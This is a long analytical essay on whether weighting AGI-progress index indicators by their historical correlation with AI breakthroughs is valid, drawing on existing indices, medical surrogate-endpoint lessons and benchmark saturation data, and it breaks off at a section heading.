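# Whether Historical Correlation Is a Valid Basis for Weighting Indicators of AI Progress toward AGI

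## What an AI progress index is and where its weights come from

An AI progress index combines several measurements, called indicators, into a single number to show how far the field has come. The indicators may be scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems), the amount of computation used to train the largest models, or investment in the industry. Each indicator's weight is its share of the total, and the weights sum to 1.

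Someone has to choose how much weight each indicator in an AI progress index gets. One proposal is to give the most weight to the indicators that correlated most closely with past AI breakthroughs. This would base the weights on the historical record rather than on someone's preferences, but it is less clear whether the record is enough to justify them.

Social scientists have long used indices of this kind. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) describes a composite index as a way to measure a complex construct by aggregating many simpler indicators. One of its examples is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to rank countries on health, education and income. Neither human development nor progress toward artificial general intelligence can be measured directly, so an index of either has to combine measures of things that should accompany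 it.

### AGI, breakthroughs and correlation

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but more precise definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* instead requires AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. A system could match a well-educated adult on every written test and still fall well short of the 95% threshold, because much economic activity is manual work. Two index makers can therefore disagree about what they are measuring even before they choose weights.

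A breakthrough is a past advance that the maker of an index counts as a major step. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts advances into three sizes: incremental "business-as-usual" work, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models of 2024 (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and "paradigm shifts" that reshape the whole field. An index maker who counts only paradigm shifts will have a handful of events. Including standard breakthroughs will add many more and may change the weights.

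*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists research breakthroughs among the indicators to watch for AGI. It calls them perhaps the most direct indicator, but says the overall effect of many small advances is hard to appreciate. The historical proposal instead uses breakthroughs as the standard for judging every indicator.

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two series move together. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact step, 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Historical correlation here means how closely an indicator moved with breakthroughs, or ahead of them, in past data. Breakthroughs are events, while indicators are series measured over time, so the index maker first has to put them in the same form, for instance by counting the breakthroughs in each year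 and comparing that count with the indicator's growth that year.

The literature on indices also uses correlation for a second purpose. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) calculate how closely indicators move with one another in order to catch redundancy. If two indicators are nearly the same series, adding both counts the same information twice. This calculation doesn't need a list of breakthroughs, and it cannot show whether either indicator is related to them.

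### A worked example

Most indices are weighted sums. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the current scores of the indicators, all on the same scale, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, then

Index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Under the simplest version of the historical proposal, each weight is the indicator's past correlation with breakthroughs divided by the sum of all the correlations:

wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

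In a made-up example, an index has three indicators, A, B and C, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Their past correlations with breakthroughs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing A's correlation by the sum of all three gives A a weight of 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53.

| Indicator | Past correlation | Historical weight | Current score | Points added, historical weights | Points added, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
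| A | 0.8 | 0.53 | 90 | 48.0 | 30.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.13 | 20 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Index | | | | 67 | 53 |

The index is 67 with historical weights and 53 with equal weights, though the state of AI is the same in both cases. B adds the same amount to both, so the whole 14-point gap comes from moving weight from C to A.

Weights also change how fast progress appears to be. Suppose that over the next year A rises from 90 to 95 and C rises from 20 to 60. The historically weighted index gains 8 points and the equally weighted one gains 15, almost twice as much from the same data.

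A reading of 67 would mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to AGI only if 100 on the scale meant AGI. That depends on how the maker built the scale, not on the weights.

### How existing indices set their weights

*Step 5*, a set of slides on weighting composite indices from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), sorts the methods into equal weights, weights from statistical methods, and weights from public or expert opinion, and warns that there is no "one-size-fits-all" solution. One of the statistical methods is regression, in which the index's maker fits an equation that predicts some outcome from the indicators and uses the fitted coefficients as weights. Weighting by historical correlation is closely related to regression, because both need a record of the outcome. Equal weights need no such record, and neither does principal component analysis, another statistical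 method on the list, which uses only how the indicators vary together.

Six published projects show the range. Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition of AGI into an AGI Score, on which 100% means AGI. The research organisation Epoch AI places models on a single scale of general capability, and the forecasting platform Metaculus runs an index of readiness for AGI. Foretell was a crowd-forecasting project at a policy research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains its method. The business school IMD gauges risk with its *AI Safety Clock*. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) presents Stanford University's ranking of countries.

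| Index | Source | What the number stands for | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | Hendrycks and colleagues | A model's closeness to AGI | Equal: 10% for each of ten cognitive components |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | A model's general capability | Relative difficulty of 41 benchmarks, which Epoch AI infers from models' overlapping scores |
| AGI Readiness Index | Metaculus | Society's preparedness for AGI in 2030 | Judgement: workshop participants had ten points each to distribute |
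| Foretell | Page and colleagues | How far forecasts depart from past trends | A simple average, or weights by judged importance |
| AI Safety Clock | IMD | Risk from uncontrolled AGI, in minutes to midnight | Undisclosed: IMD gives no formula and no weights |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Fattorini and colleagues | A country's AI activity, not closeness to AGI | Median of four team members' choices; users can change them |

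Of the six, the Vibrancy Tool shows most clearly where its scores depend on opinion. It covers 36 countries and 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars that range from research and development to public opinion. For each indicator, the country with the highest value gets 100 and the country with the lowest gets 0. Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each gave every indicator and every pillar a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. For 2023, the United States came first with 70.06, ahead of China with 40.17 and the United Kingdom with 27.21. These scores are relative, so they would not change if every country advanced in proportion.

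Fattorini and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave the education and responsible AI pillars lower weights because data on both were patchy across countries, even though the four team members thought these pillars relatively important. A weight in this index therefore partly reflects how important the team considers a pillar and partly how good its data are. Readers who disagree with the weights can change them with sliders and get another ranking. A footnote mentions regression, principal component analysis and equal weights as alternatives.

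IMD's clock is at the other extreme. It tracks progress toward what the school calls uncontrolled AGI, meaning systems that excel at cognitive tasks, act without human oversight and can operate in the physical world. It follows three dimensions: sophistication (reasoning and problem-solving), autonomy, and execution (the capacity to act on the world). IMD (2024) launched the clock at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD (2025) put it at 20 minutes after the largest single jump up to then, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March, citing the spread of AI agents and military uses of AI, among other things. The readings are based on expert opinion and a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds.

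No outsider could recompute the clock's two-minute move in March 2026 from that description, or separate the effect of better models from that of weaker regulation, which also moves the clock. IMD says that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI and that the clock exists to inform discussion. The method may be adequate for that purpose, but the clock has little value as evidence of how near AGI is, because nobody can check it.

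No published index of AI progress seems to take its weights from correlation with past breakthroughs. Two web searches and a search of preprints found none, though this is modest evidence because a laboratory or an investment fund could well keep such an index private. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine indices, most of which compare countries. Two of them do not combine their indicators into a single number. The rest use plain averages or weights that their makers assign, and the review describes none as using a record of breakthroughs.

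*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) contains the index closest in subject matter, which tracks the state of the art in machine learning over time. It measures improvement on many pairs of tasks and datasets, weighting them either equally or, in the preferred version, by the number of results researchers have reported on each. These counts are historical data, but they measure research activity, and a lot of activity in a field doesn't necessarily mean that anything important happened there.

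### The case for letting history decide

The argument for historical weights starts from dissatisfaction with fixed weights. Campello and colleagues point out that people can see fixed weights as subjective, and that countries which feel disadvantaged have good reason to attack them. Their example is the Global AI Index from the news company Tortoise Media, which based its weights on how comprehensive the source data was and acknowledged the problem of subjectivity. The same complaint applies with more force to an index of progress toward AGI, because companies may want a high reading when they are raising money or a low one when they face regulation.

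In the worked example, an index maker who chose the weights freely could set the index anywhere from 20, with all the weight on C, to 90, with all of it on A. Historical weights rule out most of that range. Anyone can see that the 0.53 came from dividing 0.8 by 1.5, and can check the weights by recalculating the correlations or by waiting to see whether the heavily weighted indicators also move with the next breakthroughs. The median of four experts' weights can't be tested this way, because the experts never said what their weights were supposed to predict.

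The maker still has some discretion, but uses it earlier, when picking the indicators, the period, the list of breakthroughs, and the rule that turns correlations into weights. If a shorter list of breakthroughs cut A's correlation from 0.8 to 0.6, the index would fall from 67 to 64. That change is much smaller than a free choice of weights allows, though a maker who tried several lists and published the most convenient one could combine a few changes of that size. The defence is strongest when the maker publishes the list and the rule before calculating anything.

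Researchers have been asking how to judge indicators of AI progress since at least 2020. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) drew up a research agenda using the Delphi technique, which collects expert opinion over several rounds of questionnaires. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 stayed for the second round, rating research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The fourth question on the agenda is which indicators (such as compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance) are most useful, and how researchers can evaluate their signal.

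The ratings show what this panel thought was missing. Finding the most useful indicators scored 4.1 for importance, and assessing the quality of a benchmark's signal scored 4.2. The highest score, 4.62, went to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, with historical data and near-term progress as the two options. Only eight people rated that question, so the score is too imprecise for the decimals to matter, but it makes sense that validation ranked highest, because a method for choosing indicators is of little use if you can't tell whether it worked. The agenda doesn't include a method for setting weights.

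The agenda's best example in favor of extrapolating from the past is a chess forecast. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the human champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which went badly, and suggest that it succeeded because chess ratings measure what Russell and Norvig wanted to predict. They say that no such metric exists for machine intelligence in general. Weighting indicators by their correlation with breakthroughs is an attempt to do without one, and it requires assumptions that the chess forecast did not.

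### Three claims that must all hold

Weighting indicators by their past correlation with breakthroughs is sound only if that correlation is real, breakthroughs are a good proxy for progress toward AGI, and the correlation will last.

Indicator A's correlation of 0.8 could be an accident of a short record or of which events someone chose to list. If so, its weight of 0.53 is noise, even though it looks precise.

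Even if the 0.8 is reliable, breakthroughs are only a surrogate outcome, an observable event that the index maker uses in place of the outcome of interest. If the listed breakthroughs mostly improved narrow skills, A is a good predictor of more narrow skills, and an index that weights A heavily could rise for years without AGI getting any closer.

Even a real correlation with the right kind of breakthrough describes only the years in which it was measured. Indicator A now stands at 90 out of 100. It may have moved with breakthroughs while it climbed from 10 to 80, but it can rise only ten more points, which would add only about five points to the index however large the next breakthrough is. More than half of the weight would then rest on the indicator with the least room to rise.

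The argument requires all three claims to hold, and each can fail separately. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 50%.

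## Choosing the outcome the weights are meant to predict

To calculate a correlation, an index maker needs a record of the indicator and a record of the outcome that it should predict. The natural outcome would be AGI, but no system exists that researchers agree is AGI, so a yearly record of its arrival contains only zeros. The correlation between an indicator x and an outcome y is

r = cov(x, y) / (SD(x) × SD(y))

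where cov(x, y), the covariance, measures how far the two vary together, and the standard deviations SD(x) and SD(y) measure how much each varies on its own. If y never changes, SD(y) is zero and the formula has no answer. A first undisputed case of AGI would hardly help, because it would supply a single event, and by then nobody would need the index.

Forecasters have the same trouble. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved cases, so nobody can grade a forecaster's record on it. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like predictions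 that had already failed. Forecasters can do well on short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain benchmark score by a certain year, and still be badly wrong about a distant and loosely defined event. Likewise, however well weights fit past data, nobody has been able to test them against the arrival of AGI.

So the index maker uses breakthroughs as a surrogate outcome. Choosing a different surrogate can change the index a great deal. In the made-up example above, indicators A, B and C had correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with breakthroughs, and the index was 67. If their correlations with AI's effect on the economy were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the same rule would give A a weight of 0.13 and C a weight of 0.53, and the index would be 39.

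### Four possible outcomes

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* sorts the signs of approaching AGI into research breakthroughs, the benchmark performance of new products, deployment across the economy, and financial markets. Market prices reflect what investors expect, so weights fitted to them would produce an index of investor opinion. The other three are plausible outcomes to predict, as is the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves, which the paper treats as an especially important kind of breakthrough.

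| Outcome | Indicators likely to gain weight | Definition of AGI it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of breakthroughs | Those that rise before notable research advances | None exactly; it depends on the list | The events differ in kind and size |
| A jump in a benchmark | Those that move with test scores, including other benchmarks | Matching the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | The size of the jump depends on the scoring |
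| Economic effect | Adoption, revenue, investment | Doing most economically valuable work | The effect may come decades late |
| AI's share of AI research | Tests of coding and of research tasks | Automating all or nearly all of AI research | The record is short, and companies hold it |

The definitions in the third column differ widely. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions accounts for some of that 69-year gap, but an index maker who fits weights to economic effects and then reads the result as closeness to human-level ability is still confusing two different targets.

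A list of breakthroughs can cover the longest period, going back decades and including advances for which no benchmark existed at the time. But its link to AGI depends entirely on the judgement of whoever compiled it, and it matters when they compiled it.

A jump in a benchmark score is easy to date and measure, but it may reflect the scoring method rather than a sudden gain in ability. Sarma and colleagues cite Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who found that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models improved smoothly under a finer measure. For example, a question might need ten correct steps and earn credit only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, the share of such questions it gets right rises from about 3% to 11% to 35%. An index maker would record a breakthrough when scoring whole questions but steady progress when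 scoring steps.

Benchmarks also leave little room for further jumps once scores are high. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. Using a benchmark score as the outcome is also circular if the index contains benchmark scores, because the tests that most resemble the chosen one will get the most weight.

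Economic effect is a suitable outcome if AGI is defined by its ability to replace human workers, but it can appear long after the capability does. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability exists from when companies deploy it and when it changes the economy. They note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. If the lag for AI were close to that long, a ten-year record would pair each year's training compute with the economic effects of much older systems. Compute could then get almost no weight even if it caused the whole effect.

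AI may well spread faster than electricity did, since software doesn't require factories to be rewired and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But the number of people using AI is a poor measure of how much it raises productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The 19% figure may not apply to newer tools, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is still a good reason not to fit weights to surveys of how much AI helps.

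Sarma and colleagues regard AI's share of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development has good reason to choose it, but it is much less suitable as an outcome for fitting historical weights. The most informative data, such as companies' internal productivity records, are proprietary, and much of the public evidence comes from researchers whose employers gain from stressing AI's contribution. A rising share is also ambiguous, because a company may need more automation just to maintain its current pace.

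Historical weighting needs a long record, which pushes index makers toward the breakthrough list. The list covers decades, but it has the loosest connection to AGI of the four outcomes. AI's share of AI research is arguably the closest to what people fear or hope for from AGI, but it has only a few years of history.

### Unlike events on one list

Another problem is that a single list can mix the three classes of advance described in AI Frontiers: routine work, standard breakthroughs such as the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts such as the pretrained Transformer, the neural network design that underlies today's language models.

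A list of past advances might contain one paradigm shift, four standard breakthroughs and twenty routine advances. If each counts as one event, routine advances make up 80% of the record, and the indicators that track routine work, such as engineering staff, will get most of the weight, even if none of them moved before the paradigm shift. The index maker could instead count the paradigm shift as 20 points, each standard breakthrough as 5 and each routine advance as 1. Each class would then contribute 20 of the 60 points, but a third of the evidence would depend on what the indicators happened to be doing around one event. Using a separate list for each class would avoid mixing them, but the list of paradigm shifts would have only one entry.

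Sorting real events into the classes is hard too. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. AI Frontiers takes this as a sign that routine development will keep closing the gap. But the first reasoning models came out between those two dates, and GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so a standard breakthrough may account for some of the 27-point gain.

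Which class of advance the weights should predict depends on how one thinks AGI will arrive. AI Frontiers argues that one more standard breakthrough, plus routine work, will be enough. On that view, the weights should predict standard breakthroughs. Sarma and colleagues also describe researchers who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits and that AGI needs a new paradigm. For them, a list of routine and standard advances tracks progress on an approach that will stall before AGI. An index maker has to take a side before computing any correlation, and the correlations can't show afterwards which side was right.

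### What medicine learned about surrogates

For decades, medical researchers have often measured surrogate outcomes, like blood pressure or tumour size, because the events that matter to patients, such as death or loss of sight, can take years to occur. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict rule for surrogates: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

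*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* breaks Prentice's rule into four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the last condition is roughly

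P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's estimate of the outcome. A measure that meets the criteria for one treatment can fail them for another. The 2024 reporting checklist *SPIRIT-Surrogate* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

Fleming and DeMets (1996) write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Researchers can usually confirm that a surrogate correlates with the true outcome. It is much harder to confirm that the surrogate captures a treatment's full effect on that outcome, because the treatment may also affect the outcome in ways nobody anticipated.

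Their best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, patients with irregular extra heartbeats have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed those beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although no follow-up trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

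CAST did check. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, describes its comparison of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo in 1,498 patients. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour (Fleming and DeMets give the threshold as ten). The investigators first kept only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved in the people they went on to treat. They then assigned 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to placebo.

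The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). Sudden deaths, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Later results showed that the third drug, moricizine, also raised the risk of death.

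Fleming and DeMets show that CAST was not an isolated case. They review 16 large AIDS trials that used the CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys. The count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 in which it did not. An improved count was therefore almost useless for judging whether the treatment worked.

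Surrogates can also miss a real benefit. In children with a rare immune disorder, the drug interferon-gamma cut serious infections by 70% without any detectable effect on the laboratory measures that researchers had planned to rely on. Fleming and DeMets still recommend surrogates for early trials, where researchers are deciding which treatments deserve a larger study.

Extra heartbeats did predict death, and a life insurer could have used them to set premiums, even though they failed as a guide to what the drugs would do. An index maker could likewise use indicators only to predict, but AI companies constantly intervene on those indicators, by buying more compute or by training models on material that resembles a benchmark. An indicator that predicted well when nobody was trying to raise it may then stop doing so. Investment can also cause both the rise in an indicator and the breakthroughs.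 Compute might rise before every breakthrough on the list even if the money mattered mainly because it paid for more researchers. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes of this kind.

The insurer also has records of deaths. Medical researchers can check whether a surrogate correlates with the true outcome, and Fleming and DeMets treat this as the easy part. An index maker can show that compute correlates with breakthroughs, but nobody can check whether breakthroughs correlate with AGI, because there is no data.

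### A capability that no past breakthrough supplied

AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4 scored 27% on the AGI Score and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored higher mainly because it could handle images and audio, work with much longer texts and do better mathematics. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, one of the ten components. This is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, also known as continual learning. Both models were frozen when training ended and began every session afresh.

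An indicator could have risen in step with every one of those gains and received a very high historical weight. It would still carry no information about continual learning, which stayed at zero throughout. Its correlation with continual learning is undefined because that outcome never varied, and its correlation with AGI is undefined for the same reason. More data of the same kind would not help, because no indicator can correlate with continual learning until that capability changes at least somewhat.

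An indicator could even give a false reading. AI Frontiers describes how models use long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) to imitate long-term memory, which works within a session but is impractical over weeks or months. If longer context windows had accompanied past breakthroughs, an index would give them weight, and their growth would look like progress on memory while the memory component stayed at zero. Indicators can also miss a real improvement, as happened with interferon-gamma. An advance in continual learning might leave compute, investment and most benchmark scores unchanged.

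A weighted sum makes it easy to overlook a critical weakness. A system that can't retain what it learned last week could still get an AGI Score of 90%, with nine perfect components and one zero, but it would be useless in many jobs. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that AI that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

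### Whether AGI could come as more of the same

Defenders of historical weights can reply that AGI will come through a series of breakthroughs like the earlier ones. If so, an indicator that predicts breakthroughs also predicts AGI, though less directly. The best support for this reply comes from the AI Frontiers article, which predicts that routine work will close the gaps in vision, hearing, speed and working memory, and will reduce hallucination rates. For continual learning, it predicts a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, one of the article's authors, estimates a 50% chance that a model with an AGI Score above 95% will be publicly released by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

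For the reply to hold, the missing capabilities have to come from the same kinds of advance as the ones on the list. This looks likely in some areas, such as spatial memory, where scores on the MindCube test rose from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5, though that is still below the human average. The evidence is weaker for world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave. An AI Frontiers article reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. The article expects routine engineering to improve this because general progress tends to lift many abilities at once, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that more fundamental advances may be necessary. On continual learning, the article relies largely on the attention the problem is getting and on remarks by the heads of AI companies.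 This is evidence that companies are working on the problem, and they may succeed, but it is weak evidence about what kind of advance they will need.

The future advance must also have the same causes as the past ones. Suppose training compute rose before most past breakthroughs because bigger training runs produced them. If continual learning comes from a new way of updating a model after training, there may be no unusual rise in training compute beforehand. The indicator would then fail to predict an advance as large as the earlier ones.

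Finally, the breakthroughs together have to cover every ability essential to AGI, and someone has to know roughly how many remain. Even an indicator that perfectly predicted the next breakthrough would not show whether AGI was two breakthroughs away or twenty. Counting them requires a definition of AGI detailed enough to show what is missing, like the ten components behind the AGI Score. Most of the information about the distance to AGI would then come from the list of gaps, and an index maker could measure those gaps directly.

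The reply is more convincing for abilities that are already improving than for those still at zero. Continual learning will be a useful test, because an index maker could record now which indicators should move before a breakthrough and then see whether they do.

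## Compiling the record of past breakthroughs and indicators

After choosing breakthroughs as the outcome, an index maker has to record which breakthroughs happened, when, and the value of each indicator at the time. People compile this record already knowing how things turned out, and that knowledge can affect which events, indicators and data they include. The resulting error is called retrospective bias. Later calculations can't remove it, because they all start from the record.

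### Four ways hindsight gets in

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, mainly as a better way to translate text. The transformer is on almost every list of AI breakthroughs today because of what other people built with it, above all GPT-3 and its successors. A list made at the end of 2017 might have left it out and put AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at the top. Choosing breakthroughs in hindsight affects the weights because the systems that made the transformer famous took enormous amounts of compute to train. If an index maker chooses events because of what followed them, and what followed was bigger training runs, part of the correlation between compute and breakthroughs comes from how the events were chosen.

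AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is a milder case. The contest's best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, by the research project AI Impacts, and about 26% in 2011, so the trend was a little over two percentage points a year. AlexNet cut the rate to 16.4%, roughly four years of progress in one. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore puts it three years ahead of schedule, or four or six years on two other ways of scaling the error. That is a real jump, though the trend is based on only two earlier contests. The jump hardly explains why so many people date modern AI from AlexNet, since much of AlexNet's reputation comes from the decade of deep learning that followed.

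Hindsight also affects which indicators an index maker considers. METR published its time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) in 2025, when AI systems were already visibly getting better at long tasks. Anyone choosing indicators now will start from well-known measures, which are well known largely because they rose. If an index maker tries 40 indicators that have nothing to do with breakthroughs and keeps those that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, about two will pass by luck, and readers who see only those two will think the maker chose well.

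Abandoned indicators cause the opposite problem, because their failures disappear from the record with them. In the 1990s, chess ratings would have been a strong candidate for any index of machine intelligence, and Russell and Norvig used them to make a successful forecast. Chess programs then kept improving for decades without becoming any more general. An index maker today would probably leave chess out as obsolete, and the record would lose a clear failure. If researchers used ten benchmarks in 2010 and only three moved with later breakthroughs, benchmarks as a class have a success rate of 30%, but the rate rises to 100% if the other seven are left out of the record.

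Finally, people revise data or fill it in later. Nobody published a regular series of training compute in 2012, so researchers later worked out AlexNet's figure from its hardware and training time. AI Impacts gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3% on one page and 16.4% on another, because the lower figure belongs to an entry trained on extra images. That difference is harmless here, but a bigger worry is that researchers take more trouble to reconstruct figures for famous systems than for forgotten ones. The record then has good data around the breakthroughs and gaps in the quiet years, which the index maker needs for comparison.

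### Six breakthroughs and seven indicators

To illustrate the problem, the table below compares six commonly proposed breakthroughs with seven indicators. The indicators are ImageNet, training compute, MMLU, METR's time horizon, SWE-bench (fixing faults in real software), FrontierMath (unpublished problems up to research level) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). Three of the proposed breakthroughs are from OpenAI: GPT-3, a language model; ChatGPT, a chatbot; and o1, the company's first reasoning model.

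"Live" means the indicator existed before the event and could still distinguish between the leading systems. "Later" means someone calculated the value afterwards. "Full" means the indicator existed but had already saturated, and a dash means there is no value. The entries refer to the field's best result at the time rather than the result of the system behind each event, because a system like AlphaGo could not label photographs.

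| Indicator and first year | AlexNet 2012 | AlphaGo 2016 | Transformer 2017 | GPT-3 2020 | ChatGPT 2022 | o1 2024 | Saturated since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error, 2010 | Live | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Yes, by 2015 |
| Training compute, as a series from 2018 | Later | Later | Later | Live | Live | Live | Has no ceiling |
| MMLU, 2020 | – | – | – | Later | Live | Full | Yes, by 2024 |
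| SWE-bench, 2023 | – | – | – | – | Later | Live | In effect, by 2026 |
| METR's time horizon, 2025 | – | – | – | Later | Later | Later | Near the limit of its tasks in 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | Later | Hardest tier, in 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | Later | Still in use |

Several entries are close calls. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, four months before MMLU, so its MMLU score does not count as a live reading. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, and FrontierMath appeared in between. The table uses the September date. With the December date, FrontierMath would count as live, though with only a few weeks of history. Counting compute as live is also lenient, because leading companies had stopped publishing the compute behind their best models by 2023, and the recent figures are often outsiders' estimates.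 A stricter index maker would count compute as live only for GPT-3.

Most of the gaps exist because benchmarks quickly stop being useful. ImageNet lasted about five years and MMLU about four. By 2015, the best programs made fewer errors on ImageNet than the better of two human annotators, who got 5.1% of the images wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset that companies usually report, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, less than two and a half years after the original benchmark was released. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026, 14 months after launching it. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

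The six breakthroughs are about 2.4 years apart on average, so fewer than one will occur, on average, during the lifetime of a benchmark that lasts two years. An index maker will therefore rarely find a benchmark that is still informative and has also been in use through several breakthroughs.

### Counting what is left

The table has 42 cells, but only six are live, and three of those are for training compute. Including values filled in later raises the total to 16, but those values are the most open to hindsight bias. Years without a breakthrough also enter the correlation, but they can't replace missing events. An indicator that was live for only one breakthrough gives one chance to check whether it rose beforehand.

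The totals also depend on which breakthroughs are listed, and reasonable people would choose differently. Someone who wants only research advances might drop ChatGPT, a hugely popular product built on a model much like its predecessors. AlexNet could also be dropped if breakthroughs must be large jumps relative to the trend. Someone else might add AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which became famous in November 2020. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the count of live pairs, and the number in brackets also includes values filled in later.

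| Indicator | All six events | Without ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT and AlexNet | All six plus AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| Training compute | 3 (6) | 2 (5) | 2 (4) | 4 (7) |
| MMLU | 1 (2) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 2 (3) |
| SWE-bench | 1 (2) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (2) |
| METR's time horizon | 0 (3) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | 0 (4) |
| FrontierMath | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
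| Humanity's Last Exam | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Total | 6 (16) | 4 (12) | 3 (10) | 8 (19) |

MMLU has zero, one or two live pairs, depending on whether a chatbot and a protein model count as breakthroughs. Dropping two events halves the total number of live pairs. METR's time horizon, perhaps the most quoted measure of recent progress, has no live pairs under any of these lists, because METR began publishing it after all of the events. An index maker could still weight it using the filled-in values, but should say so.

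### A list made by rule

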